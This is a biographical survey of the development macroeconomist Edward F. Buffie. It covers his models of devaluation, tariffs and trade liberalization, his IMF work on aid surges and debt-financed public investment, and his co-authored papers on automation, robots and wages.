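# Edward F. Buffie: development macroeconomist and co-author of the IMF robot papers

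## Yale, Indiana and the study of trade policy, 1981–2001

Edward F. Buffie is an American macroeconomist who spent most of his career studying tariffs, devaluations, foreign debt and public investment in poor countries. Outside that field, people mostly know him for *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution? (The Correct Answer is Yes)*, which he published in 2018 with Andrew Berg and Luis-Felipe Zanna, two economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The paper finds that automation raises output and worsens inequality. In his work on trade, Buffie had long studied what happens to wages, jobs and investment while an economy adjusts to a shock, and he took much the same approach in the robot paper, where the shock is cheaper machines.

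Buffie earned his doctorate at Yale. His Indiana University faculty page gives the year as 1982 and the Mathematics Genealogy Project gives it as 1981, perhaps because he finished the dissertation in one year and received the degree in the next. The dissertation's title, *Three Essays on Macroeconomic Policy in Less Developed Countries*, would also describe much of his later work. His advisers were Carlos Díaz-Alejandro, a specialist in Latin American trade and finance, and the trade economist Jonathan Eaton.

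*Mexico 1958-86*, a chapter by Buffie and Sangines Krause (1989) that grew out of a 1987 conference, lists him as an associate professor at Vanderbilt University. By 2001 he was at Indiana University Bloomington, but the affiliations on his publications do not show what year he moved. He taught macroeconomic theory and economic development at Indiana. From 1990 to 1995 he was an associate editor of the *Journal of Development Economics*. Indiana University's *2025 Bloomington Retiring Faculty* (2025) lists him among the staff who retired between July 2024 and June 2025.

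### Four terms

Buffie works mostly with general equilibrium models, which solve for all markets together, so that a change in one alters prices and wages in the others. Suppose a government puts a tariff on imported shoes. A model of the shoe market alone shows a higher price and more local production. A general equilibrium model also includes the workers who leave farms for the shoe factories, the higher cost of living that raises wage demands elsewhere, and the exporters who then can't afford those wages. Economists use these models because the indirect effects can outweigh the direct one.

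The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another when their relative price changes. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of machines, and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is zero, firms need their inputs in fixed proportions, as a bakery needs a set amount of flour per loaf. The sign of several of Buffie's results depends on this elasticity.

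A transition path is the year-by-year course an economy takes from its starting point to its new long-run position. A reform can be beneficial in the long run and still cause years of unemployment along the way.

Hand-to-mouth households spend all their income each period and own no capital. With no savings to draw on, they consume less as soon as their wages fall. They matter more in Buffie's later work than in his early papers.

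### Devaluation when factories run on imports

A government that runs short of foreign currency can devalue. In the textbook account, exports become cheaper for foreigners and imports more expensive at home, so spending shifts towards domestic goods and output rises. Buffie doubted this account because of what poor countries import. In Mexico in 1986, consumer goods made up only 5.5% of private-sector imports. Most of the rest were used in production, so a weaker peso raised Mexican firms' costs.

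In *Import Compression, Real Wages, and Underemployment* (1990), Buffie built a small model of this economy. One sector makes manufactured goods for the home market, protected by import quotas, and another makes goods for export. Both use labour, imported inputs and a fixed stock of capital. In manufacturing, unions or a minimum wage keep pay high and tie it to consumer prices. Elsewhere pay is much lower, rises quickly when labour is scarce and falls only slowly when it is not. In Mexico in 1977, for example, the average farm labourer earned 34% of what an industrial worker did.

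If manufacturing wages follow prices one for one, a 10% devaluation works through that economy as follows.

1. The peso prices of exports and of imported inputs both rise by 10%.
2. Households find that their cash buys less. They save to rebuild it, so their spending on manufactures lags and the price of manufactures rises by less than 10%.
3. Manufacturers now pay 10% more for inputs, and wages follow an index that includes the dearer export goods. Their selling price has risen by less than either cost, so they cut output and jobs.
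4. Export firms can sell at a 10% higher price and their workers' pay has not yet caught up, so they want to hire. If they can absorb the people whom manufacturers lay off, nobody is out of work for long, but those people now produce less than they did before. If export technology is inflexible, firms hire few of them and open unemployment appears.

The trade balance does improve, since households are spending less than they earn. But real output in this model always falls.

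Governments that fear this outcome often ration imported inputs instead, as Mexico did after 1982. Buffie thought that worse. He derived the condition under which a tighter quota costs manufacturing jobs:

ε + cs > σ(1 − γα)[1 − c(1 − s)t/(1 + t)]

Here ε measures how readily consumers switch between manufactures and export goods, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between imported inputs and the bundle of labour and capital. The share of extra spending that goes on manufactures is c, and the share of extra income that households save is s. The weight of manufactures in the cost of living is γ, the degree to which wages follow prices is α, and the tariff that would restrict imports as much as the existing quota does is t.

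In one of Buffie's own cases, c and γ are 0.5, s is 0.2, ε is 0.3, σ is 0.6, and there is no initial quota. With fully indexed wages, the left side of the inequality is 0.4 and the right side is 0.3, so employment falls. To hold employment steady, wages could rise only two-thirds as fast as prices. If an existing quota acts like a 20% tariff, they could rise only 57% as fast. The inequality fails only when firms can replace imported inputs much more easily than consumers can replace manufactures, which Buffie considered unlikely.

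Unemployment fades as wages outside manufacturing fall, but the economy ends up with lower output and more people in low-wage work than before. The trade balance may not improve, because when manufactures become more expensive, consumers buy more of the goods that the country could have exported. Mexico had sizeable surpluses in 1983 and 1984, but by the end of 1985 its payments problems had returned and it was still in recession. This pattern fits the model, though one country's history can't confirm it, and oil prices and debt were also changing.

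The result on devaluation is less general than the Mexican chapter alone would suggest. In an earlier model of Buffie's, from 1986, the country makes a single good and exports part of it, and foreign demand for it rises when the currency falls. If the economy is stable and firms hire more labour when imported inputs become more expensive, devaluation in that model raises employment and improves the balance of payments. Whether devaluation hurts seems to depend heavily on whether the sector with the good jobs gets any of the extra export demand, and in the 1990 model it gets none.

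Ali challenges the 1986 result in *Does Stability Preclude Contractionary Devaluation?*, which reworks the model equation by equation and finds an inconsistency. When Buffie works out the immediate effect of devaluation, he fixes the money wage and lets prices jump, so the real wage jumps too. When he tests whether the economy is stable, he assumes the real wage moves only gradually. Because the theorem links stability to the immediate effect, the inconsistency affects its central claim. In Ali's corrected version, devaluation can raise or lower employment and improve or worsen the payments balance, so the reassuring result no longer holds and a harmful devaluation remains possible.

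*Does devaluation cause stagflation?*, a statistical study of ten industrial and developing countries, supports the traditional view that devaluation raises output. It found that in most of them the gain in demand outweighed the harm from more expensive inputs. A sample that mixes rich and poor countries is a weak guide to an economy like Mexico's in 1982, but the result is evidence against treating contraction as the normal case.

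### A rigid wage and the best tariff

A wage that does not fall also changes the case for free trade. The standard advice for a small country that cannot influence world prices is to have no tariff, because a tariff raises prices for consumers and draws workers into making goods the country could buy more cheaply abroad. This advice assumes that every worker has a job and is paid a wage that reflects what they could produce elsewhere.

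Suppose instead that the real wage is stuck too high and some people are out of work. For a small change in the tariff, the change in national welfare is roughly

dW = t·dM + (w − v)·dL

where t is the tariff per unit, M is imports, w is the wage, L is employment at that wage, and v is the value of what the newly hired would otherwise have produced. At a tariff of zero the first term vanishes. So if a small tariff creates jobs, it raises welfare. As the tariff climbs, the loss from forgone imports grows, and the best tariff is the one at which the two terms cancel.

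A tariff on consumer goods raises the cost of living. If pay follows the cost of living, money wages rise everywhere, and exporters, who must sell at world prices, lay people off. Only a general equilibrium model picks up this effect. A tariff on imported inputs is worse, since it raises firms' costs directly. Buffie (1987), *Real wage rigidity and optimal commercial policy in less developed countries*, analyses this problem. He later summed up his findings in the endnotes to his study of Mexico (Buffie (1990), *Notes*). When the rigid wage covers the whole economy, the best available trade policy often combines export promotion with an "escalated" tariff structure, with higher rates on finished goods than on inputs. When the rigidity sits mainly in the industries that compete with imports, he saw a strong presumption in favour of protection, because the gain then comes from moving people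 into those industries and out of low-paid work elsewhere.

He had in mind Mexico, which grew fast behind trade barriers from the mid-1950s until about 1970. Many economists held that this strategy had deprived farming of resources, worsened underemployment and could no longer sustain growth. Buffie and Sangines Krause found little support for this view. Output grew by 6.7% a year on average, real manufacturing wages by about 4%, and by one estimate the share of families in poverty fell from 45% in 1958 to 30% in 1969. These figures don't show that the trade barriers caused the gains, and Buffie and Sangines Krause give as much credit to low taxes on profits, tight control of the money supply and rapid growth in bank lending.

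### The 2001 book

Buffie brought these strands together in *Trade Policy in Developing Countries* (2001). The book opens with quotations from two camps in the debate over outward-oriented regimes, which favour exports and low trade barriers, and inward-oriented regimes, which shelter domestic industry so that it can replace imports. The trade economist Jagdish Bhagwati, who defended the outward-oriented strategy, wrote in 1987 that its wisdom "may be considered to have been settled." The other camp included Gerald Helleiner, who wanted a fresh review without prejudgements, and Helen Shapiro and Lance Taylor, who called the debate inconclusive.

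Buffie accepted that free traders' studies had shown there was no sound case for tariffs and quotas that double or triple domestic prices. But he objected that free traders claimed much more than this, since the failure of extreme protection does not settle what a government should do about moderate protection. He thought economists knew far more about bad trade policy than about the best policy.

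The strongest argument against tariffs is the theoretical one that governments should subsidise hiring if firms hire too few people, subsidise investment if they invest too little, and leave trade free. A tariff addresses these problems only indirectly and also distorts what people buy. Buffie (2001), in *The Trade Policy Debate*, called this argument powerful. In the chapter *Underemployment, Underinvestment, and Optimal Trade Policy* (Buffie, 2001), he replied that, in practice, finely targeted subsidies invite fraud and need a capable tax office, which many poor countries lack, while a tariff is comparatively easy to collect. He also said that direct subsidies might leave a government in a weaker strategic position than trade taxes, but admitted that nobody knew how much this mattered.

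He built a model to find out which tariffs might then be right. It has an export sector, an import-competing sector and a nontraded-goods sector, each accumulating its own capital. The economy starts under free trade, with too many people in low-wage work and too little investment. A planner who must balance the budget chooses a value added tax, an export subsidy and separate tariffs on consumer goods, inputs and capital goods.

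Buffie said the results had "something for everyone." Escalated tariffs did more to raise investment and reduce underemployment than export promotion did. But fairly high protection was best only when combined with large subsidies to primary exports, such as crops and minerals. Without those subsidies, the best effective rate of protection was 10–30%. (The effective rate measures how much protection raises a firm's value added. If a product sells for 100 on the world market and contains inputs worth 50, a 20% tariff on the product alone raises value added from 50 to 70, an effective rate of 40%.) In many cases the protected industry became a net exporter.

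I would put more weight on the low figure than on the high one, if only because of Buffie's own argument about administration.

A state that cannot run a wage subsidy honestly will probably struggle to run an export subsidy honestly too, which leaves it with modest tariffs. The model's numbers also depend on how much underemployment and underinvestment it starts with, and assuming less of them gives smaller tariffs.

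### Getting from high tariffs to low ones

Many countries had tariffs far above even Buffie's higher figures, so his model implied that they should cut them. But governments had often abandoned such reforms. *Liberalization and the Transition Problem, Part I* (Buffie 2001) cites a research project led by Bhagwati and Anne Krueger on 22 attempts at liberalization before 1980. Governments gave up 16 of them within five years. A World Bank study put the failure rate at 64%, and at 83% for first attempts to open a severely distorted trade regime. That study left out Sub-Saharan Africa and any attempt that lasted less than two years, so the true rate was probably higher.

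One reason is that a tariff cut causes temporary unemployment. Sheltered industries lose jobs straight away, while export firms take time to expand and may hire few people until wages or the currency fall. The effect depends on the kind of reform. By the logic of the Mexican model, loosening quotas on imported inputs should usually create factory jobs, whereas cutting tariffs on the goods those factories make threatens those jobs. In some of the cases Buffie worked through, losses during the transition were so large that the best reform left tariffs well above the level he would have chosen for a country starting afresh.

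Doubt that the tariff cuts will last makes this worse. Buffie (2001), in *Liberalization and the Transition Problem, Part II*, points out that a laid-off worker who expects the old tariffs to return has less reason to look for work in the export sector. Consumers react too, in a way that Guillermo Calvo had worked out earlier. Suppose a refrigerator costs 130 with the tariff and 100 without it. A family that expects the tariff back next year buys one now instead of waiting until it needs one, as it would if the cut looked permanent. When enough families do this, imports surge and the country has to pay for them in foreign currency.

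Mexico was an example under President José López Portillo (1976–1982). Consumer imports rose more than changes in prices and incomes could plausibly explain, and Buffie attributed much of the surge to people who expected the strong peso and freer trade to end soon.

*Trade Liberalization, Credibility and Self-Fulfilling Failures* (Buffie 1995) shows how a reform can fail because people expect it to. In the paper, everyone knows the government will abandon liberalization if the central bank loses too much of its foreign currency reserves. If people trust the reform, they buy imports at a normal pace, the reserves hold and the reform survives. If they don't, they rush to buy imports, the reserves drain away and the government brings back the tariffs. Buffie derived the conditions under which the same policy can either succeed or fail. Under some of these conditions, liberalization is most likely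 to succeed when money can move freely across the border, plausibly because households can then pay for a burst of spending with foreign assets or loans and not only out of the central bank's reserves.

The theory is hard to test because, to an outside observer, a sound reform that people distrusted looks much like an unsound one that they distrusted for good reason. Reserves also run out when a government starts with too few of them, or when it loses tariff revenue and fails to cut spending or raise other taxes. Buffie granted that these simpler explanations may be right in many cases.

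The theory concerns how to reach freer trade and is not a case against it. Later work used the theory in the same way. Tatum (2005), in *Sustaining Imperfectly Credible Trade Liberalization*, found that temporary unemployment makes a reversal more likely and that cutting tariffs gradually makes a reform last longer.

The book's chapter on foreign investment is less favorable to liberal policy. Buffie found that when foreign firms compete with local ones in the home market for manufactures, they often displace more domestic capital than they bring in, and underemployment worsens in the long run. The prospects were better when the foreign firms brought technology that spread to other firms, and when the government required them to export and to take local partners. He concluded that countries should not let foreign firms invest wherever they liked.

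Patrick Conway reviewed *Trade Policy in Developing Countries* (Buffie, 2001) for the *Southern Economic Journal* (Conway, 2002). The review extracts on Cambridge University Press's page for the book praise its "judicious simplification", its attention to dynamics and credibility, and the three chapters that teach graduate students how to build and solve such models. Publishers choose extracts to sell books, so these are poor evidence of how other trade economists received the argument for moderate tariffs. Conway's praise for the teaching chapters does match a concern in Buffie's introduction, where he complained that journals hide their methods behind phrases like "it is straightforward to show", when nothing about those methods is straightforward for a graduate student.

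## Models of aid, public investment and debt with the IMF

Buffie's work with the IMF goes back at least to November 2004, when he published *Exchange Rate Policy and the Management of Official and Private Capital Flows in Africa* with Catherine Pattillo of the IMF, Christopher Adam of Oxford and Stephen O'Connell of Swarthmore College. The four later wrote more papers about foreign aid, one of which grew out of work they did for the IMF's Africa Department in late 2005.

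A second group worked on public debt. Andrew Berg presented its project at an IMF conference in Washington in November 2010, with slides titled *Public Investment, Growth, and Debt Sustainability* (2010). He listed Buffie, Pattillo, Raphael Espinoza, Rafael Portillo and Luis-Felipe Zanna as his partners. Buffie stayed at Indiana throughout, though the IMF's *Research Bulletin* lists him as a visiting scholar from 11 June to 6 July 2012.

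The first group dealt with how central banks should handle the currency when aid suddenly rose. The second dealt with how much a poor country can safely borrow to build roads and power stations, a problem for finance ministries and the IMF itself.

### What to do with aid dollars

Suppose donors give a government $100 million towards teachers' pay. Teachers are paid in local currency, so the government exchanges the dollars at the central bank and spends the proceeds, which adds to the money in circulation. If the central bank does nothing more, prices tend to rise. It can take the money back out by selling the dollars, but that strengthens the local currency and hurts exporters. It can also sell government bonds, which pushes up interest rates.

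*Monetary Policy Rules for Managing Aid Surges in Africa* (Adam, O'Connell and colleagues, 2007) uses a general equilibrium model to compare these options. When the government spends all the aid as it arrives, the choice matters little. Under a pure float, the central bank sells the aid dollars at once and otherwise stays out of the market. A rise in aid worth 2% of GDP raises the currency's value by about 2.4%, and the economy adjusts smoothly.

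Problems start when the government doesn't spend all of the aid. African governments spent about 75 cents of each extra aid dollar on average, and those still fighting inflation tended to use more of the rest in place of printing money. People then expect lower inflation, so the many who hold both dollars and local currency want more local currency just when the government is creating less of it. Under a pure float, the central bank doesn't supply the difference, so the currency rises steeply. Builders, barbers and others who sell only at home would have to cut their prices sharply to restore balance, but they cut them slowly and lose customers.

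The table gives the first-year effects of an aid increase of 2% of GDP in a country that starts with 10% inflation. The government uses a quarter of the extra aid to print less money.

| First-year change | Pure float | Reserve buffer plus float | Managed float |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the local currency | +14.1% | +6.0% | +0.8% |
| Inflation, percentage points | −10.5 | −4.2 | 0.0 |
| Output of goods and services sold only at home | −1.6% | 0.0% | +0.7% |

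With a reserve buffer, the central bank holds the aid dollars until the government spends the money they represent, then sells exactly that amount. With a managed float, it buys and sells dollars to keep the currency close to its usual slow rate of depreciation. The managed float works better because people who want more local currency can buy it from the central bank with dollars, so its price doesn't have to jump. The gap is wider in a country that starts with 25% inflation, where the currency gains 17% under a pure float and still only 0.8% under a managed one.

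In 2005 the IMF favoured relying equally on dollar sales and bond sales. Adam and colleagues found that this did worse than either the buffer or the managed float. Interest on the new bonds adds to the deficit, and selling bonds drains money from an economy that may already have too little.

In *Riding The Wave* (2008), Buffie, Adam and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about aid increases that last many years. They recommended a managed float with little or no attempt to offset the growth in the money supply.

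These results depend on how readily people switch between currencies. If people rarely switch, the policies differ much less. Adam and colleagues set this elasticity of substitution at 2, but they had no reliable estimates for any African country, and estimates for Latin America ranged from 0.75 to 7. The advice also assumes that people trust the government. In the journal version of the first joint paper, Buffie, Adam and colleagues (2004) recommended a managed float when the commitment to low inflation is firm. Where people suspect that donors will leave and the government will keep spending, they thought it safer to hold back some of the aid at first. Buffie had made much the same point about tariff cuts that people don't expect to last.

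African central banks were already doing part of this. Between 1998 and 2004, those in low-inflation countries initially put about a third of large aid increases into reserves. But many also sold bonds aggressively, even though, in the model, they have little reason to.

### Borrowing to build

By 2010 aid was falling short of what donors had promised, and poor countries were looking elsewhere for money. Debt relief had cut the external debt of the poorest countries by about 90%, and private lenders were interested in lending to them again. Ghana had sold a $750 million bond abroad in 2007 at an interest rate of 8.7%.

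The IMF and the World Bank judged such borrowing with 20-year projections and rated a country as risky if its debt was likely to pass certain thresholds. Jeffrey Sachs complained that the exercise was "built on the flimsiest of foundations". The projections generally had no explicit link between investment and growth, so a loan to build a port raised a country's projected debt without the port raising its projected GDP. That could make borrowing look more dangerous than it was. The IMF needed a model in which infrastructure, growth, taxes and debt affect one another.

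Buffie, Berg and colleagues (2012), in *Public Investment, Growth, and Debt Sustainability*, supplied one. A simplified version has two main equations. The first gives output:

y = A · z^ψ · k^α · l^(1−α)

Here z is usable infrastructure, k is private capital, l is labour and A is general productivity. The exponent ψ measures how much infrastructure matters. At the value of 0.17 in the paper, 1% more infrastructure directly raises output by about 0.17%. It also makes private capital more productive, so firms eventually invest more. The second equation shows how infrastructure accumulates:

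z(t) = (1 − δ) · z(t−1) + s · i(t)

The government spends i on new projects, and a share s of that spending, called public investment efficiency, becomes usable infrastructure. A fraction δ of the old stock wears out each year.

The government has to pay for the road now, but the extra tax revenue comes only after firms have built factories along it. Until then someone has to consume less. If the government raises taxes, hand-to-mouth households cut their spending straight away. Richer households have little access to foreign loans, so they cut investment as well as consumption, and this delays the growth that was supposed to bring in the extra tax revenue.

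In the main simulation, an average low-income country starts with infrastructure spending of 6% of GDP. The increase in spending is 5% of GDP in the second year and 7% in the third and fourth, and then tapers to a permanent 3%. Grants and loans with a real interest rate of zero cover about half the cost for the first eight years, and value added tax covers the rest. Sixty cents of each dollar become usable infrastructure, which earns a return of 25% a year. Hand-to-mouth households make up 60% of consumers.

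The tax rate rises from 15% to 18.9% by the fifth year and is still above 18% in the twentieth. Private consumption and investment fall by about 1% at first and stay low for a couple of years. After 20 years the country has nearly 45% more infrastructure but only 3.3% more private capital.

The long-run results are much better, with infrastructure 50% higher, GDP and wages about 13.5% higher and consumption 9.3% higher. Roughly half of the gain in output comes directly from the infrastructure (1.5 to the power 0.17 is about 1.07) and the rest from the private capital that follows it. Even so, the tax rate has to stay at 16.3%, because projects that return 25% a year don't quite pay for themselves. Most of the benefit goes to private firms and households, and the government collects only a small part of it in tax.

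Buffie and colleagues thought it implausible that a government could raise the tax that much in four years. So they let it borrow from commercial lenders abroad, at 6% after inflation, and raise taxes more gradually:

τ(t) = the smaller of the tax cap and τ(t−1) + 0.25 · [τ* − τ(t−1)] + 0.02 · (excess debt)

In this rule τ is the tax rate and τ* is the rate that would stop the debt from growing. Each year the government closes a quarter of the gap between them and adds a little more if debt is above its target. The cap is 17% at first and 19% from the eighth year.

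With these loans the plan works. The early fall in consumption nearly disappears, and the government takes 11 years to reach a 19% tax rate. But the debt grows without limit if only 20 cents of each extra dollar becomes infrastructure, if the government is slower to raise taxes, or if export prices fall permanently by about a quarter relative to import prices. Borrowing at home doesn't solve the problem either. It costs more and brings in no resources from abroad, so the state still takes them from local households and firms.

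### The model in country work

IMF staff first used the model in Togo. In *As You Sow So Shall You Reap*, Andrle, David and colleagues (2012) simulated the government's investment plans with it and checked the growth forecasts in the standard debt projections. By 2019 the IMF had made more than 65 country applications of this model and a related version for countries rich in natural resources.

In *Some Policy Lessons from Country Applications of the DIG and DIGNAR Models*, Gurara, Melina and Zanna (2019) reviewed these applications. They credited Berg with the idea of a model to complement the debt projections and called Buffie "the mastermind of the DIG [debt, investment and growth] model".

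In a typical application, staff enter a country's own figures and compare plans. For Botswana, they asked what would happen if efficiency rose from 60% to 80% over ten years and the return on public projects from 15% to 20%. In the model, GDP outside mining grew 1.2 percentage points a year faster than without the reforms.

Across the applications, Gurara and colleagues found that gradual investment programmes were safer than ones that spend heavily at the start, and that more aid or more domestic tax revenue lowered the risk of a debt crisis. Staff obtained these results from closely related models, so the agreement among the results is much weaker evidence than 65 independent studies would be. It shows that the conclusions hold for many combinations of starting figures, but a mistake in the shared equations would affect the results for every country.

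The assumed return on infrastructure is the most obvious place for such a mistake. Buffie and colleagues admitted that estimates were "all over the map", though they thought most of the evidence pointed to high returns. The median return on World Bank projects in Sub-Saharan Africa was about 20%. But Warner (2014), in *Public Investment as an Engine of Growth*, studied the results of large, lasting investment drives in low-income countries and found that investment was only weakly linked to growth, and only to growth in the same year. Berg and Pattillo, who had helped develop the model, authorised the release of Warner's paper.

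In the model's main simulation, the programme adds roughly half a percentage point a year to growth, which is short of a boom and could easily get lost in the data. But Warner also looked for long-run gains and found little sign of them, which is a good reason to run the model with a return far below 25%. When Buffie and colleagues combined a 10% return with low efficiency and poor collection of user fees, GDP rose by only 2.5% in the long run and consumption fell by 1.2%.

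Tax limits are a second weak point, because economists cannot calculate how large a tax rise voters will accept. Buffie and colleagues had no estimates of how quickly governments in low-income countries adjust taxes, so they had to choose the numbers in the tax rule themselves. Those choices can determine whether a plan ends in growth or a debt crisis in the model.

### Does waste make new spending less worthwhile?

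*Some Misconceptions about Public Investment Efficiency and Growth* (Berg, Buffie and colleagues, 2015) showed that, under standard assumptions, a government that wastes half its investment budget gets no less growth from additional spending than an efficient government does. The economist Lant Pritchett had argued roughly the opposite in 2000, and the IMF had made a claim similar to his in its *World Economic Outlook* of October 2014.

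If a country spends $100 million a year on infrastructure, wastes none of it, and 5% of its infrastructure wears out every year, its stock eventually settles at $2 billion, where the $100 million it adds each year just replaces what wears out. A country that spends the same amount but wastes half adds only $50 million a year, and its stock settles at $1 billion.

If both countries then raise spending by 10%, their infrastructure stocks eventually reach $2.2 billion and $1.1 billion, 10% more than before. In the output equation above, equal percentage increases in infrastructure raise output by equal percentages. With an exponent of 0.17, output rises by about 1.6% in both countries, before private investment responds.

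The same thing holds for a single extra dollar. It buys s units of infrastructure, and each unit adds ψ·y/z to output. But z itself equals s·i/δ after a long history of steady spending, so the product is

s · ψ · y / (s · i / δ) = ψ · δ · y / i

and s cancels out. In a column for VoxEU, *Public investment efficiency and growth*, the team imagined an economist who visits a country and learns that its planning ministry has always wasted half the money. The economist already knows the country's GDP and its past spending, and on the whole has no reason to change the growth forecast. Each dollar buys half as much as the economist thought, but roads are also twice as scarce, and each one is worth twice as much.

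If the two countries are otherwise alike, waste still lowers the second country's output by about 11% every year. But this doesn't imply that the second country gains less, in percentage terms, from new spending.

The result does not hold when efficiency changes. If the second country cuts its waste from 50% to 40%, its infrastructure eventually grows by a fifth with no extra spending. A rushed programme that overwhelms the ministry has the opposite effect. Low efficiency did so much damage in the 2012 simulations because efficiency fell from 60% for earlier spending to 20% for new spending.

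It also fails if the elasticity of substitution between public and private capital differs from the value of one used in the output equation. If the elasticity is below one, firms have more trouble replacing missing roads and electricity with their own capital, so scarcity matters more and the wasteful country gains more from new spending. If it is above one, the efficient country should gain more.

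The calculation also assumes that both countries have the same ψ, meaning that infrastructure is equally useful in both once it exists. This third condition seems the most doubtful in practice. In an appendix to the 2012 paper, Buffie and colleagues pointed out that a country that struggles to build an electricity grid probably struggles to keep it running too. In that case the old intuition is partly right, but because of poor operation rather than waste during construction.

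The team also estimated how strongly output was related to public capital in each of 102 developing countries from 1970 to 2011. They compared these estimates with an index of how well governments manage investment, which was available for 54 of the countries, and found no significant correlation. With so few countries and a rough index, a moderate relationship could easily go undetected, so the result is consistent with the theory but only weak evidence for it.

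### Putting the labour market back

The 2012 model left out the divide between well-paid and badly paid jobs that had been central to Buffie's model of Mexico. Wages adjust until everyone has a job, and all workers earn the same. The model can therefore show whether an investment programme raises the general wage, but not whether it reduces unemployment or moves workers out of badly paid jobs.

Gurara and colleagues noted in 2019 that an extension with labour market frictions was under way. Buffie's later work includes *Debt, Investment, and Growth in Developing Countries with Segmented Labor Markets*. In a segmented market, similar workers earn different pay depending on where they work, and those in the worse jobs can't simply move to the better ones. Two public investment programmes with the same effect on GDP and debt can therefore differ a good deal in how many people they move into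 better-paid work. Buffie also studied public-private partnerships, inflation targeting and the effects of minimum wages in poor countries.

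## The robot papers of 2016 to 2018

While IMF staff were applying the public investment model in a series of poor countries, Berg, Buffie and Zanna asked what happens to pay in rich countries when machines become good enough to do much of the work that people do. Their article on the question, *Robots, Growth, and Inequality*, appeared without equations in the September 2016 issue of the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development*.

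They reasoned that a robot that can do a person's job adds to the supply of labour, which pushes wages down. Robots are also a better investment than the warehouses and conventional machinery that people work with, so for a while investors build less of these, and wages fall further. Berg and colleagues argued that the owners of capital would buy the extra output, at first mostly as investment and later as consumption too, in answer to the obvious objection that nobody would be left to buy it.

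In the article's baseline simulation, robots are close but imperfect substitutes for people, and it takes 20 years before productivity gains outweigh competition from robots and push wages up. Another simulation divides workers into low-skill labour, which robots replace easily, and skilled labour, which robots make more productive. Someone without a degree may count as skilled if, for example, their job depends on empathy. Low-skill workers make up about half the labour force. Over 50 years, their real wage falls by 40% and their share of national income drops from 35% to 11%.

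The three economists wrote that they were "mainly speculating" about new technology, that robots had not yet shown up in productivity statistics, and that technology did not seem to be the main cause of rising inequality in many countries.

Berg, Buffie and Zanna presented the full model in Pittsburgh on 11 November 2017. The programme for the Carnegie-Rochester Conference, *The Consequences of Transformative Technical Progress for the Macroeconomy* (2017), lists it as the last paper of the two-day meeting, with Doug Hanley as discussant. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018), an IMF working paper from May 2018, sets out the equations. The *Journal of Monetary Economics* published their article of the same title later that year, followed in the same issue by Hanley's four-page *Comment on "Should we fear the robot revolution?"* (2018). They thanked Hanley in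 the working paper but do not seem to have published a reply.

### What the earlier models left out

In most older models of technical change, better machines are simply more capital. Progress in these models can widen the gap between high and low pay, but it raises everybody's pay. That is hard to reconcile with the long fall in low-skill wages in the United States after 1980.

A few economists had already modeled machines that compete directly with people. In *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012) described an economy in which people live for two periods. The young are unskilled and save part of their wages to buy machines and skills, and the old live off both. When machines improve, the young earn less and save less, so the next generation starts with fewer machines and fewer skills. In one example, machines become ten times as productive, and the unskilled wage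 drops at once from 5.10 to 2.53. People who are already old gain, but every later generation is worse off, even though total output ends up higher than before.

*Robots*, by Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), kept this pattern of saving but put robots in separate firms that need no workers. Other firms combine labour with ordinary machines. Better robots draw investment away from those machines, and wages fall because each worker has fewer machines to work with.

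Berg and colleagues saw two gaps in the models by Sachs and his co-authors. In the 2015 model, robots don't make ordinary capital more useful. But a warehouse is worth more with robots stocking its shelves, so investors should eventually build more warehouses, which raises the demand for people as well. The second gap is that wage earners do all the saving in both models, whereas most regular wage earners in the United States live from one pay check to the next.

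The long-run effects of robots depend heavily on who saves. If workers save, a fall in wages cuts investment and the economy can shrink, but if the owners of capital save, the same fall raises their profits and they invest more. Two models can therefore predict the same effect of robots on pay this year but completely different effects over the next 30 years.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had offered a more hopeful model in 2016, in which automation takes over old tasks while people move into new, more complex ones that machines cannot do. In the long run, wages rise and labour's share of income can recover. According to Berg and colleagues, robots are the only capital in that model and one representative household does all the saving, so it has the same two gaps in another form. They also found it hard to tell from the model what happens to the absolute level of wages during the transition.

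### The benchmark model

The slides for a talk in Philadelphia in January 2018, Berg, Buffie and Zanna's *Robots, Growth, and Inequality* (2018), give the production side in one line:

Q = F[K, V(L, bZ)]

Q is output, L is human labour, and K is traditional capital, meaning buildings, conventional machinery and whatever else workers use. Z is robot capital, which includes AI, computers, sensors and networks as well as robots, and b is how productive each unit of it is. The function V combines human labour and robot capital into total labour services, and F combines those services with traditional capital to produce output.

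The results depend mainly on the elasticity of substitution between robots and labour (σ₂) and the elasticity between traditional capital and the blend of labour and robots (σ₁). A third number, θ, is traditional capital's share of production costs.

Workers spend all their income. Capitalists own both kinds of capital and do all the saving. Because rapid investment is costly, they can change the two stocks only gradually. Wages adjust until everyone has a job.

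Now suppose that robots improve, and that this raises the total supply of labour services by 1% before anyone has had time to invest. The buildings and conventional machines are the same as before, so each unit of labour services is worth less, by θ/σ₁ percent. But people are now scarcer relative to robots, so an extra worker adds more services than before, by 1/σ₂ percent. Wages fall if the loss is larger than the gain, which happens when

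σ₂ > σ₁/θ

If the cost share is 0.35, the robot-labour elasticity is 2.5 and σ₁ is 0.5, the loss is 0.7% and the gain is 0.4%. Wages fall because the robot-labour elasticity is above the threshold of 1.43. If σ₁ is 1 instead, the loss is 0.35% and the threshold is 2.86, so wages rise very slightly. Sachs and Kotlikoff had found a condition of the same form, with skilled labour in place of traditional capital.

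So the first result depends on numbers that economists know only roughly. Estimates of σ₁ run from 0.4 to 1.2, and Berg and colleagues chose 0.5 because newer studies tend to find low values. They knew of no direct statistical estimate of σ₂. Historical data on information technology suggested about 2.1, but many technology experts expected future machines to replace people much more easily. Most of the simulations therefore use 2.5 or more. When σ₂ is 5, wages fall for any σ₁ in the estimated range.

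### Why wages recover

Lower wages and better robots raise the return on both kinds of capital, so capitalists invest. At first much of the money goes into robots. Later, as robots make buildings and conventional machines more profitable, traditional capital grows too, and firms need more workers to use it.

In the benchmark, more productive robots must eventually raise wages above their starting level. Capitalists keep investing until returns are back to normal, which in the simulations means 11% a year before depreciation. Traditional capital then costs firms as much as before, but robot work costs less because each robot does more. Competition leaves firms with no excess profit, so the saving goes to the only other input, human labour, as higher wages. With the paper's starting figures, robots that are 10% more productive raise the long-run wage by about 0.7%.

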